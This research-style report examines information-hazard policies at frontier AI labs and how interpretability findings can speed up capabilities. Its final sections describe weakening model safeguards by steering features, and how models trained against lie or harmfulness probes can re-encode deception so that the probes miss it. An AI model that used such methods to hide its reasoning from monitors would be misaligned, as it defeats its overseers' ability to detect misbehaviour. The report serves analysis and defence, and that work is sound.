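# Information-hazard policies at frontier AI labs and how far they cover interpretability research

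## What an information-hazard policy is and what counts as evidence of one

An information-hazard policy is an organisation's rules for deciding what to disclose, to whom and when, so that the information does not cause harm. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might use one to decide which details of an experiment to publish. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability, face similar decisions. Some of what their researchers learn could help others build stronger models or get around the safeguards on models already in use.

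The decision is especially awkward for interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Much of this research aims to make AI safer, and outside researchers can build on it only if they can read it. But explaining how a model works can also give readers ideas for building a better one.

### Bostrom's definition and the types that matter for AI

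The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He set aside harm from false information. Because the definition requires only a risk, a paper on a dangerous-looking technique can be an information hazard even if the technique turns out to be safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis pointed out in a February 2020 explainer. The group suggested the weaker term "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and advised against calling a whole field, such as biology, an information hazard. That advice also suits interpretability, where the risk depends on the particular finding.

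Bostrom's 2011 paper lists more than thirty types of information hazard, including spoilers for novels. Six of them cover most of what could go wrong with AI research. The examples below are this report's own, since the paper predates today's language models.

| Type | Source of the risk | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific, detailed data | The complete training recipe for a frontier model |
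| Idea hazard | A general idea, without the details | Word that a certain change to a model's design is worth trying |
| Attention hazard | Attention to something already public | A lab's remark that one neglected old paper explains its latest gains |
| Enemy hazard | An adversary who grows stronger by learning something | An attacker learns which internal signals a lab's misuse monitor reads |
| Competitiveness hazard | A rival who gains an advantage, with or without ill will | A competing lab learns how a company filters its training data |
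| Development hazard | Progress in a field that gives people more dangerous abilities | A finding that lets every developer train more capable models sooner |

Data, idea and attention hazards differ in how much information must get out before it can cause harm. An idea hazard requires very little, since Bostrom noted that showing something is possible is sometimes enough to set a capable group to work on it. Attention hazards mean that a lab may have reason not to repeat information that is already public, because an adversary with a thousand public ideas to choose from still gains from learning which one works.

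The other three types differ in who gets hurt, and they make the definition wider than most people expect. A lab that loses customers because a rival copied its methods has suffered from an information hazard. A development hazard comes from a technology that is prone to accidents or open to abuse by all sorts of people, rather than from a particular rival. Bostrom also gave a reason for a leader in some technology to worry about its own discoveries. If a country can keep its weapons secret only while they are about one generation ahead of its enemies', inventing faster does not lengthen its lead, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. An AI lab whose results leak faster the further ahead it gets would be in the same position.

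Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the harm. An organisation can also do less research on a topic, or publish more when the danger comes from people having only part of the information.

### Where "exfohazard" comes from

In July 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to how people used the short form "infohazard". He wanted to keep the word for the unusual case of information that you would rather not hear yourself, such as the ending of a book you are halfway through. A cheap recipe for nuclear weapons made from household materials is different, because someone who knows it might well profit by selling or using it, while society as a whole would much prefer that nobody knew it. The personal kind had given the word a spooky reputation,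 and Yudkowsky did not want that reputation attached to the ordinary problem of dangerous knowledge.

Readers suggested replacements. Yudkowsky first favoured "sociohazard", then preferred a reader's pun, "outfohazard", but noticed that he kept changing it to "exfohazard" in his head. An exfohazard is information that may help the individual who learns it but harms everyone if many people know it.

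Several commenters replied that Bostrom's paper had already given the field a shared meaning for the word, which covered both the recipe and the spoiler. On this view, the collectively destructive sense is the common and important one, so the personal sense should get a new name ("cognitohazard" was already in use). Convergence Analysis had likewise described harm to the knower as only a subset of information hazards.

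Another complaint in the same discussion, more relevant to judging companies, is that listeners tend to hear "infohazard" as "something we should all want suppressed", while the formal definition also includes "something I want suppressed". That gap helps anyone who wants to hide misconduct. A lab could also call an ordinary trade secret an information hazard and be correct by the 2011 definition.

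Both "infohazard" and "exfohazard" stayed in use. The *Information Hazards* index page on the forum LessWrong lists an "Internal Infohazard Policy" that the AI safety company Conjecture published two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, and then posts from late 2022 and 2023 with "exfohazard" in their titles. Anyone looking for a lab's policy has to search for both words, though the lab may use neither.

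### What an interpretability finding looks like

Developers specify how a neural network learns, but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes interpretability as the attempt to find out what a network has learned. Researchers in the mechanistic branch look for the internal computation that produces a behaviour.

One of the best-known findings of interpretability research is the induction head, a type of attention head that helps a language model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, and attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with induction heads is more likely to predict "sat" and then "on the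 mat", because those words followed "The cat" the first time.

Two attention heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head copies information about each word onto the word after it, so "sat" carries a trace of "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the later head attends to "sat", which has the matching trace, and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The procedure works on any sequence, including random ones that weren't in the training data, so it cannot be a stored table of common phrases. Regular attention heads learn it during standard training, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025).

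The finding drew interest because induction heads seemed to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. This ability lets a user teach a model a new task with a few examples in the prompt. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) followed 34 models through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, induction heads formed suddenly, and at the same point the models became much better at in-context learning. The evidence was causal for small models made only of attention layers, since removing the heads removed much of the ability. For large models it was correlational, and the researchers called their case circumstantial.

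Later work has narrowed the claim somewhat. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that learning a task from examples depends mainly on a different component, the function vector head, which holds a compact representation of the task. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads did about as little damage as removing heads at random. The results disagree partly because Olsson and colleagues measured how much prediction improves between the 50th and 500th tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks. Many function vector heads also start as induction heads. Models that gain layers during training, or that run text through the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction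 heads than a standard model does, according to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026).

A reviewer at Anthropic in early 2022 could not have known any of this. People usually have to decide whether to publish an interpretability finding before researchers have worked out how much it explains.

### Capability externalities

A capability externality is an unintended speed-up of AI capabilities that results from research with another purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, introduced the idea by comparing two ways to raise a model's score on a safety measure. A researcher can improve the score alone, or make a change that also makes the model smarter in general. For example, one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate, and accuracy is a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not treat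 added capability as bad in itself, since smarter models can be safer or more dangerous. They ask researchers to measure both effects and report whether safety improved more than capabilities.

That test works for a method that changes a model. It would catch fewer of the effects of interpretability research, because a study may leave the model unchanged, and any speed-up comes later, when someone else uses the findings to build something. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) gives a simple equation that uses two settings to predict when induction heads will form: the amount of data in each training step and the length of text the model handles at once. The size of the model does not affect the timing. How often and how reliably pairs of words recur in the training data strongly affects whether the heads form. Every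 developer has to choose these settings and training data, so knowing their effects could help someone train a better model, though the study does not show that anyone has done so with the equation. Research on induction heads did inform the design of H3 and Hyena, two alternatives to the standard transformer architecture.

### Four things that are not information-hazard policies

A lab uses an information-hazard policy to decide whether spreading a finding would harm people and, if so, who may have it and when. Frontier labs withhold a lot of information, mostly for reasons other than preventing such harm.

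Unlike an information-hazard policy, trade secrecy is concerned with whether a competitor could use the information to take the company's business. Bostrom listed the tools that firms use to protect what they know, including patents, non-disclosure agreements, physical security and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. A patent may suit the company because it keeps rivals from selling an invention, but it does nothing about a development hazard because it makes public how the invention works.

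Protecting model weights limits who can copy a model. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has the file containing them has the model. Locks, access controls and encryption help protect that file, but they do little to contain a finding like the induction head, which a researcher can explain in conversation.

A lab's model-release rules cover whether a model is safe enough to release and with what safeguards. That decision is separate from what the lab publishes about the model, since a lab could withhold a model and still publish everything it learned by studying it, or sell access to a model without publishing anything about how it works.

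Staff confidentiality agreements limit what employees may repeat outside the company. They are a means of enforcement, and they protect trade secrets and dangerous findings alike. An agreement that forbids employees to share "confidential information" does not establish who decides what is confidential, or on what grounds.

A single procedure may do several of these jobs. A publication review is an internal check that a paper or post must pass before release. The same reviewer might look for trade secrets, legal problems and dangerous content. An embargo, a fixed delay before a finding is published, could protect a product launch or give engineers time to fix a weakness. A publication review is therefore evidence of an information-hazard policy only if the reviewer can block a release because it could harm people outside the company.

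### Four grades of evidence

Outsiders rarely get to read a lab's internal rules, and what they can find out varies a lot in quality. From strongest to weakest, the evidence comes in these grades:

1. Published rules: the text of the policy is public.
2. Acknowledged procedure: the lab says that a procedure exists but does not publish it.
3. Reported practice: current or former staff describe the practice, usually through the press.
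4. Inferred practice: outsiders deduce a practice from what the lab does and does not publish.

The grades reflect how well outsiders know that a policy exists, not how good the policy is. A lab could publish weak rules, or enforce strict ones that nobody outside has heard of. A published policy also can't show whether anyone follows it. A former employee may be a better source on that, though one with an incomplete view and perhaps a grievance.

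Inferred practice comes last because missing publications have many possible causes. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, found that only 15% reported a countermeasure against misuse and 43% had not released their code. The missing code might have been a precaution, but those papers had not given security as the reason, so the reviewers could count it as one only by assumption, to reach the most charitable estimate. Similarly, a lab that stops publishing interpretability papers may be withholding dangerous results or protecting commercial ones, or its team may have moved to other work.

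A search that finds no policy at a lab does not show that the lab has none. Companies don't publish most of their internal rules, and the staff who could describe them may have signed confidentiality agreements. The rules may also be part of a general publication review with a generic name. Even if the rules work, outsiders will see little evidence of them, because the papers they block are never published.

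A lab may even have a safety reason to hide the policy itself, because publishing a list of the interpretability topics it holds back would show its rivals which ones may be valuable. Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts at suppression tend to backfire, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

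This argument justifies keeping the list of topics secret, but not the procedure. A lab can say who reviews a draft, what the reviewer weighs and how long an embargo may last without revealing any findings, and Conjecture published similar rules in 2022. If a lab publishes no procedure, that is some evidence that it doesn't have one, but the evidence is weak because companies generally disclose little about their internal rules. If the lab does have a procedure, outsiders can't check whether it is any good.

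## How interpretability findings can speed up AI capabilities

A developer might use an interpretability finding to design a new network architecture, fix a fault in an existing one, or choose training data and settings. The most direct use is to read a model's internal state during training and reward the model based on that reading.

### A better architecture: H3 and Hyena

Most language models rely on attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called the state. At every token, the new state is a matrix A times the old state, plus a matrix B times the current token. By 2022 these models did well on audio but predicted language worse than attention-based transformers, and nobody was sure whether the design was at fault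 or had just received less tuning.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated this question in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* using two toy tasks. They credited Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads for the idea that these tasks matter. In the first, the model reads a random sequence containing a special marker. When the marker reappears at the end, the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. The second task, associative recall, uses pairs. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is "2", because "a" was paired with "2".

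| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The toy-task scores come from two-layer models, and the perplexities come from models with about 125 million parameters.

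Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state space models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. It computes three signals from the input, Q, K and V, and combines them as

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number and each SSM is a small state space model. In the example above, the shift part remembers the previous token, so the first multiplication lets "2" through only because "a" came just before it. The diagonal part then stores "2" for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by Q releases it. Induction heads solve the same problem in a similar way.

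The H3 layer closed most of the gap with transformers, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6 against 20.6. It's less clear that interpretability contributed to the hybrid's further gain, because Gated State Spaces, an older design, reached 19.8 with two attention layers. Adding attention to both designs shrank H3's lead from 3 points to 0.2, presumably because the attention layers did the recall that H3 was built to do.

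The largest H3 hybrid tested, with 2.7 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. That speed came from the state space design, which was older than the work on induction heads. Interpretability helped make the fast design good enough at language to be worth using.

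In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) tried to replace attention entirely. They made the induction and recall tasks harder and used them to identify three properties of attention that a replacement would need. The replacement's operation has to depend on the input, its parameter count must not grow with text length, and it has to be able to connect any two positions. In Hazy Research's announcement, also titled *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), the team wrote that the work "would not have been possible" without earlier long-sequence models, methods for long convolutions, and research on the "mechanistic understanding of Transformers", including the induction heads paper.

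Hyena alternates long convolutions, which mix information from all earlier positions, with gates, which multiply the result by numbers computed from the input. At about 350 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute. It ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but was slower on texts below roughly 4,000. Hyena scored 97.2% on an associative recall task 131,000 tokens long, compared with 0.6% for H3.

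Poli and colleagues also noticed that designs ranked in the same order on the toy tasks as on the Pile. This result may be more useful to a developer, who could reject most new ideas after training a tiny model instead of a large one.

### Whether those designs lasted

Neither H3 nor Hyena became a standard part of the leading models whose architectures are public, but many of those models now mix occasional attention with recurrent layers, which need less compute. In *hybrid attention*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka names Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 as typical recurrent layers and writes that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next places three Gated DeltaNet blocks before each attention block. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 69 layers of a related type and 24 attention layers.

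The layout looks like the H3 hybrid, but that doesn't show it was derived from H3, and Fu and colleagues were themselves comparing H3 with an existing hybrid. Some developers have also returned to full attention. MiniMax did so for its M2 model after using a form of attention that takes less compute (*LLM Architecture Evolution*, 2025).

People who worry about publishing interpretability research used H3 as a test case. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, argued that H3 and Hyena were unlikely to bring powerful AI much closer but showed that the danger was more than theoretical. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan replied that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that Chan knew of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or kept its benefit as models grew. Chan attributed this to the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's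 observation that general methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human insight.

Chan cautioned that so few capability advances of any kind survive that we learn very little from each failure, and that a single success inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that one finding in 200 leads to a major advance. A lab that published 50 findings would have a 78% chance of seeing no harm, and its clean record would be almost no evidence that the next finding was safe.

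In 2024, after reading about Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, Chan became much less confident in the earlier claim that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models. Mamba's designers also named mechanistic interpretability as an inspiration and tested their model on an induction task. Chan still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, since researchers had long studied models on toy tasks, but called this line of work the best argument that mechanistic interpretability has real capability externalities.

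### Removing a fault: attention sinks

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts says he thinks the field has already improved models many times. Potts, who wants more people to work on interpretability, cites H3 among several cases. His broader claim is that studying attention sinks and outlier values, two oddities inside transformers, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements".

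This disagreement is partly about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis guided by intuition and trial and error, whereas Chan mainly meant mechanistic interpretability. An information-hazard policy is safer if it uses the broader definition, because an informal finding can help a competitor as much as a rigorous one.

Attention sinks form because an attention head can't give every token zero weight. The softmax function forces the head's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so even when no available token is relevant, the attention has to go somewhere. It tends to go to the first token, whatever that token is. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) reports that the first token received 46.7% of all attention in an ordinary 15-billion-parameter model, and 83% in one layer.

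Outlier values, which are extremely large numbers in a few fixed positions of a model's internal state, often occur at the same tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that these outliers get more pronounced as models grow and make it harder to train and run models at low precision. Low-precision formats save memory by storing each number with fewer digits, and fitting one enormous value into such a format leaves less precision for the ordinary values.

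Developers have dealt with this in at least two ways. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models give each head a learned value that competes with the tokens for attention, so excess attention can go there harmlessly. *LLM Architecture Evolution* describes this as a built-in attention sink. A second approach is a gate, and there is much better evidence of its effects.

Qiu and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, trained more than 30 variants of two models on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The best variant multiplies each attention head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, which can reduce the output of a head that has nothing useful to add. On the 15-billion-parameter model, after 400 billion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. A simpler gate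 with only 1.6 million extra parameters lowered perplexity to 5.792. Adding 400 million parameters in standard components lowered it only to 5.964.

The gate also cut the first token's share of attention to 4.8%, and the average peak value inside the model from 1,053 to 94. Qiu and colleagues attribute the model's improvement to two other effects of the gate, rather than to removing the sink. The gate adds a non-linear step between two operations that would otherwise collapse into a single simple one, and it sets much of a head's output close to zero when that output is irrelevant to the current token. Their weaker variants support this explanation.

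| Variant | First token's share of attention | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.1 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.1 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.8 |

A model whose gate couldn't go below 0.5 kept nearly all of its attention sink and still got almost half of the improvement in perplexity. A model with a shared gate got most of the improvement, even though the first token received 30% of the attention.

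Removing the sink may matter more for long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended the models to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text test and the ordinary one scored 31.7. The researchers suspect that ordinary models depend on the sink to balance their attention and that much longer texts upset this balance, but they have no rigorous theory of it. The outlier values seem to have caused problems during training as well. At a high learning rate, training failed for one ordinary model but succeeded for its gated counterpart, and the researchers suggest that smaller peak values reduce rounding errors.

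On balance, Potts is right that studying faults such as attention sinks and outlier values led to useful engineering, but gated attention probably owes more to ordinary experiments with architectures than Potts's account implies. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists gated attention among the fixes motivated by a 2024 analysis of attention sinks, but that analysis can't have motivated every fix on the list, which includes a gating method from 2023, *Quantizable Transformers*. Qiu and colleagues describe a different starting point. Gates had been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and when the team took apart an earlier design with many components, they found that much of its benefit came from the gate alone. They also name *Quantizable Transformers* as the closest earlier work, however, and its designers added gates specifically to get rid of outlier values by letting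 attention heads do nothing.

Gated attention, by contrast, has clearly lasted. NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper one of its best-paper awards, and its committee expected the idea to spread widely. Alibaba used the gate in Qwen3-Next and kept it in the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and in Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The 24 attention layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro also have gates. Chan's statement that nothing of this kind had reached a state-of-the-art model was reasonable in 2023. Anyone repeating it now would have to argue that the study of sinks and outliers played no real part in gated attention, or that this study wasn't interpretability research.

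### Choosing data and settings

Before an expensive training run, a developer has to choose the model's size, its training data and many other details, usually based on smaller trial runs. An explanation of what happens inside the network could replace some of those trials. Aoyama and colleagues found an equation for when induction heads form, which is one candidate for such an explanation.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a runner-up for the NeurIPS award, is another example. Superposition is when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by overlapping their representations. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore took a toy model that Anthropic had built for interpretability research and varied the amount of overlap. When overlap was strong, the model's error fell in inverse proportion to its width (its number of dimensions), and open language models followed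 the same pattern. This offers an explanation for why bigger models are reliably better, a pattern the whole industry depends on. The researchers hope it will help predict when such gains can be improved and when they will stop, but they did not use the theory to train a better language model.

Interpretability could also show what a model would learn from a single piece of training data. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, gives the example of a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time.

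To see this in advance, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that researchers can label in words. For each feature, Goodfire calculates how strongly the training step would push the model in that feature's direction, multiplies this by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. The result is a list of what the text would teach the model. For the pirate text, the list included encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So", neither of which anyone had meant to teach.

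A developer could use the list to drop or rewrite data, or to keep the maths and block the pirate talk during training. Deleting the unwanted direction from the training step fails because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire says other algorithms can block it, but admits that ordinary methods, such as training on pairs of pirate and non-pirate answers, would handle this toy example. This is the least proven of the routes so far. If it worked at scale, a developer would waste less data and computing power on unwanted lessons, which would help general capabilities as much as safety.

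### Using a model's internal state as a training signal

Goodfire's larger aim, which it calls "intentional design", is to use interpretability tools to control what a model learns at each step, instead of training it, testing it and adjusting the training method for the next attempt. The company compares this change to the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering. It says it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence and wants these methods to help with alignment, or getting models to share human values.

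Its main result so far concerns hallucinations, false statements that language models present as fact. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, works best when a program can easily check the answer, as in maths or coding. Checking the facts in a long answer is slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead got the score from the model's internal activity, using probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept in that activity. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters.

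1. The model writes a long answer. One probe finds the factual claims in it, and a second estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model has to decide in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and then write the retraction or correction.
3. Another probe scores that text. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.
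4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The researchers trained the probes on examples labeled by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search. Using the probes to score the first 300 steps of training then cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

The headline result, 58% fewer hallucinations, is for the whole system. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the retrained model making fewer false claims, and 13 came from fixing claims that the probes caught. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing its answer, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The full system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each claim and used the probes to choose among them. With the probes and inserted corrections, even the original model made about 31% fewer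 false claims. Prasad and colleagues used the same Gemini setup to label the training data and grade the results, so any blind spots it had would affect both, although they also checked samples by hand.

This looks like a safety improvement with hardly any capability externality, by the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. The retrained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), and its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a 2-point drop on MMLU.

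The method may carry more risk than the result. Prasad and colleagues also asked the model to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates to choose from, choosing with the probes succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often than choosing by these ratings. The model evidently held information about which corrections were right that its ratings didn't capture. A developer could look for similar information in other tasks where good answers are hard to check, and use it to train a more capable model. The researchers already suggest training models to write shorter code and reasoning without losing performance, which would make them cheaper to run.

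Another worry is that a model trained against a probe will learn to fool it. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model, and the probes kept working in their experiment.

### How much faster AI has progressed as a result

None of these studies measures how much sooner a capability arrived because of interpretability. They measure how much better one model is than another, which doesn't show the speed-up because someone might soon have found the same improvement another way. The associative recall task, for example, came from a 2016 paper on neural network memory, so researchers trying to fix state space models could have found it without Olsson and colleagues. Estimating the speed-up requires knowing how long that would have taken, and nobody has worked that out for any of these cases.

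The acknowledgements in papers are weak evidence as well. Researchers can cite a fashionable result that had little influence on them, or forget to credit an idea that shaped the whole project. Companies also have good reason to keep their best methods secret, and the NeurIPS committee remarked that the field was moving away from sharing results about language models openly. If a closed lab had used an interpretability finding to improve its flagship model, it probably wouldn't have published a paper about it. The public cases therefore set a rough lower limit on how often interpretability findings speed up capabilities work, but they are almost no help in estimating the upper limit.

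One commenter in the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discussion pointed out that the papers that used interpretability to advance capabilities all relied on Anthropic's broad study of how transformers work. The commenter expected research on a narrower subject, such as a model's values, to be less useful to people who only want a stronger model. Others replied that broad research is more likely to uncover safety problems that nobody has thought of yet. Both can be true, in which case the findings that most advance capabilities would often be the ones that safety researchers most want to read.

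## How interpretability findings can be misused or lose their value as a safety check

Interpretability findings can also cause harm without speeding up AI progress. People can use them to damage a model on purpose, or to persuade others that AI is better understood than it is. Even a well-meaning developer can cause harm by training a model to pass an interpretability tool's checks until the tool stops working.

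### Changing a model for the worse

A researcher who finds a concept inside a model can often change how strongly it affects the model's behaviour. In December 2024, Goodfire released Ember, a hosted service that let customers search for features such as "conciseness" in two of Meta's Llama models and turn them up or down. One of Goodfire's demonstrations made a Llama model much more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

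People can use interpretability findings to strengthen a model's safeguards or to weaken them, and some have used them to weaken the safeguards of open-weight models. A company that hosts a model can notice such changes and close the customer's account, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights.

Attackers could also benefit from learning how a safety tool works. In *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said that frontier labs already routinely use probes as guardrails. He declined to explain how all of Goodfire's own guardrails work, because that would make them easier to get around. A lab that publishes a paper on its misuse probes faces the same problem.

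### Goodfire's written policy on misuse

When it launched Ember, Goodfire also published a safety policy, a rare example of written rules on the misuse of interpretability tools. Goodfire described three measures:

1. It removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours.
2. It monitored and filtered both what users sent to the service and what the models produced.
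3. Safety researchers who wanted to study the removed features could ask for access by email, and Goodfire would assess each request.

Goodfire didn't explain who decides that a feature is harmful, how many features it removed, or what a researcher has to show to get access. It also planned to release the sparse autoencoders behind Ember openly within weeks, but didn't say in either announcement whether that release would leave out the removed features. If the release included them, anyone able to run the Llama models could have avoided the filter.

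The policy probably no longer covers what Goodfire sells. Goodfire's current product is Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on customers' models. The *Silico Terms of Use* include none of the three measures. They forbid customers to break the law or infringe other people's rights, and they let Goodfire suspend an account that poses a security, legal or operational risk to the company, the platform or anyone else. Feature filtering would also be harder to apply to Silico, since customers can bring their own models and Goodfire no longer has a single set of features to check.

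Goodfire still has some controls on Silico. The platform's agents run on OpenAI and Anthropic models, and Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire adds its own guardrails to theirs, including a language model that acts as a judge and monitors that read internal activity. Goodfire wants customers to talk to the company before doing cybersecurity work on the platform. It would let a customer remove the safeguards from a small open model, which Balsam considers harmless, but not from a highly capable agent with trillions of parameters. Balsam thinks guardrails are fairly easy to build, but that it is hard to know when to apply them without blocking legitimate research.

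Goodfire published rules for Ember, but for Silico it has only acknowledged that a procedure exists. Outsiders know less about the newer controls, though these may be stricter than the old ones.

### False assurance

Interpretability can also make AI look safer than it is. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a false claim that the firm used to lobby against regulation. The review, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, found that developers still generally trained, tested and monitored models without relying on any understanding of their internal workings.

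The research behind the firm's claim was real, and the firm exaggerated only the conclusion. Withholding that research would have been a poor remedy, because the best way to answer such a claim is to explain clearly and publicly what the methods can't do. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that companies publish selectively and that this can mislead people. An information-hazard policy could make this worse if it lets a lab announce that a safety tool works but withhold the paper on how it fails.

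### Why rewarding a model for passing a check can ruin the check

Suppose a probe is used to detect lying. The model's internal state at some layer is a list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight from a list *w* and adds the results to get a score, *w · h*. A high score means the model is probably lying.

Suppose a developer uses a probe to detect lies and penalises high probe scores during training. The model can lower its score by lying less, or by representing its lies in a way the probe doesn't measure. For example, suppose the model's internal state is two numbers and the probe has weights (1, 0). Before training, a lie appears as (5, 0) and scores 5. After training, it might appear as (0, 5) and score 0, although the rest of the network can still use the information. The score would also fall if the model lied less, so the developer can't tell from the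 score which change has occurred.

Yudkowsky warned in 2022 against training a model on what interpretability tools show, writing that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this practice "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model got there or on what their tools show about that process, because they need those tools to notice when the model misbehaves.

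Experiments with probes have given mixed results. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared two training methods. When the model learned by imitating example texts, including toxic ones, adding the probe limited toxicity no better than ordinary methods did, and the model partly evaded the probe. The probe could still detect toxicity after the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

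*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares training a model against fixed probes with training it against probes that are updated as the model changes. With fixed probes, the training penalty could fall to zero while the model kept complying with harmful requests, as the critics predict. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the model became less harmful and less dishonest, and simple probes could still detect both traits.

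In both studies, new probes fitted after training could find the bad behaviour even when the model had evaded the old ones. This result is better than Mowshowitz's argument would suggest, but an auditor needs labelled examples to fit a new probe. Those are easy to get for toxic text or harmful answers. They would be much harder to get for a kind of deception that nobody has caught yet, which is where the check matters most.

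### The dispute over Goodfire

The argument turned to a particular company, Goodfire, in February 2026, when it published its plan for intentional design. Critics objected that the field needs interpretability tools as a held-out test. A lab that has used its detectors in training is in much the same position as a teacher who gave students the exam questions in advance and can no longer use the exam to find out what they know.

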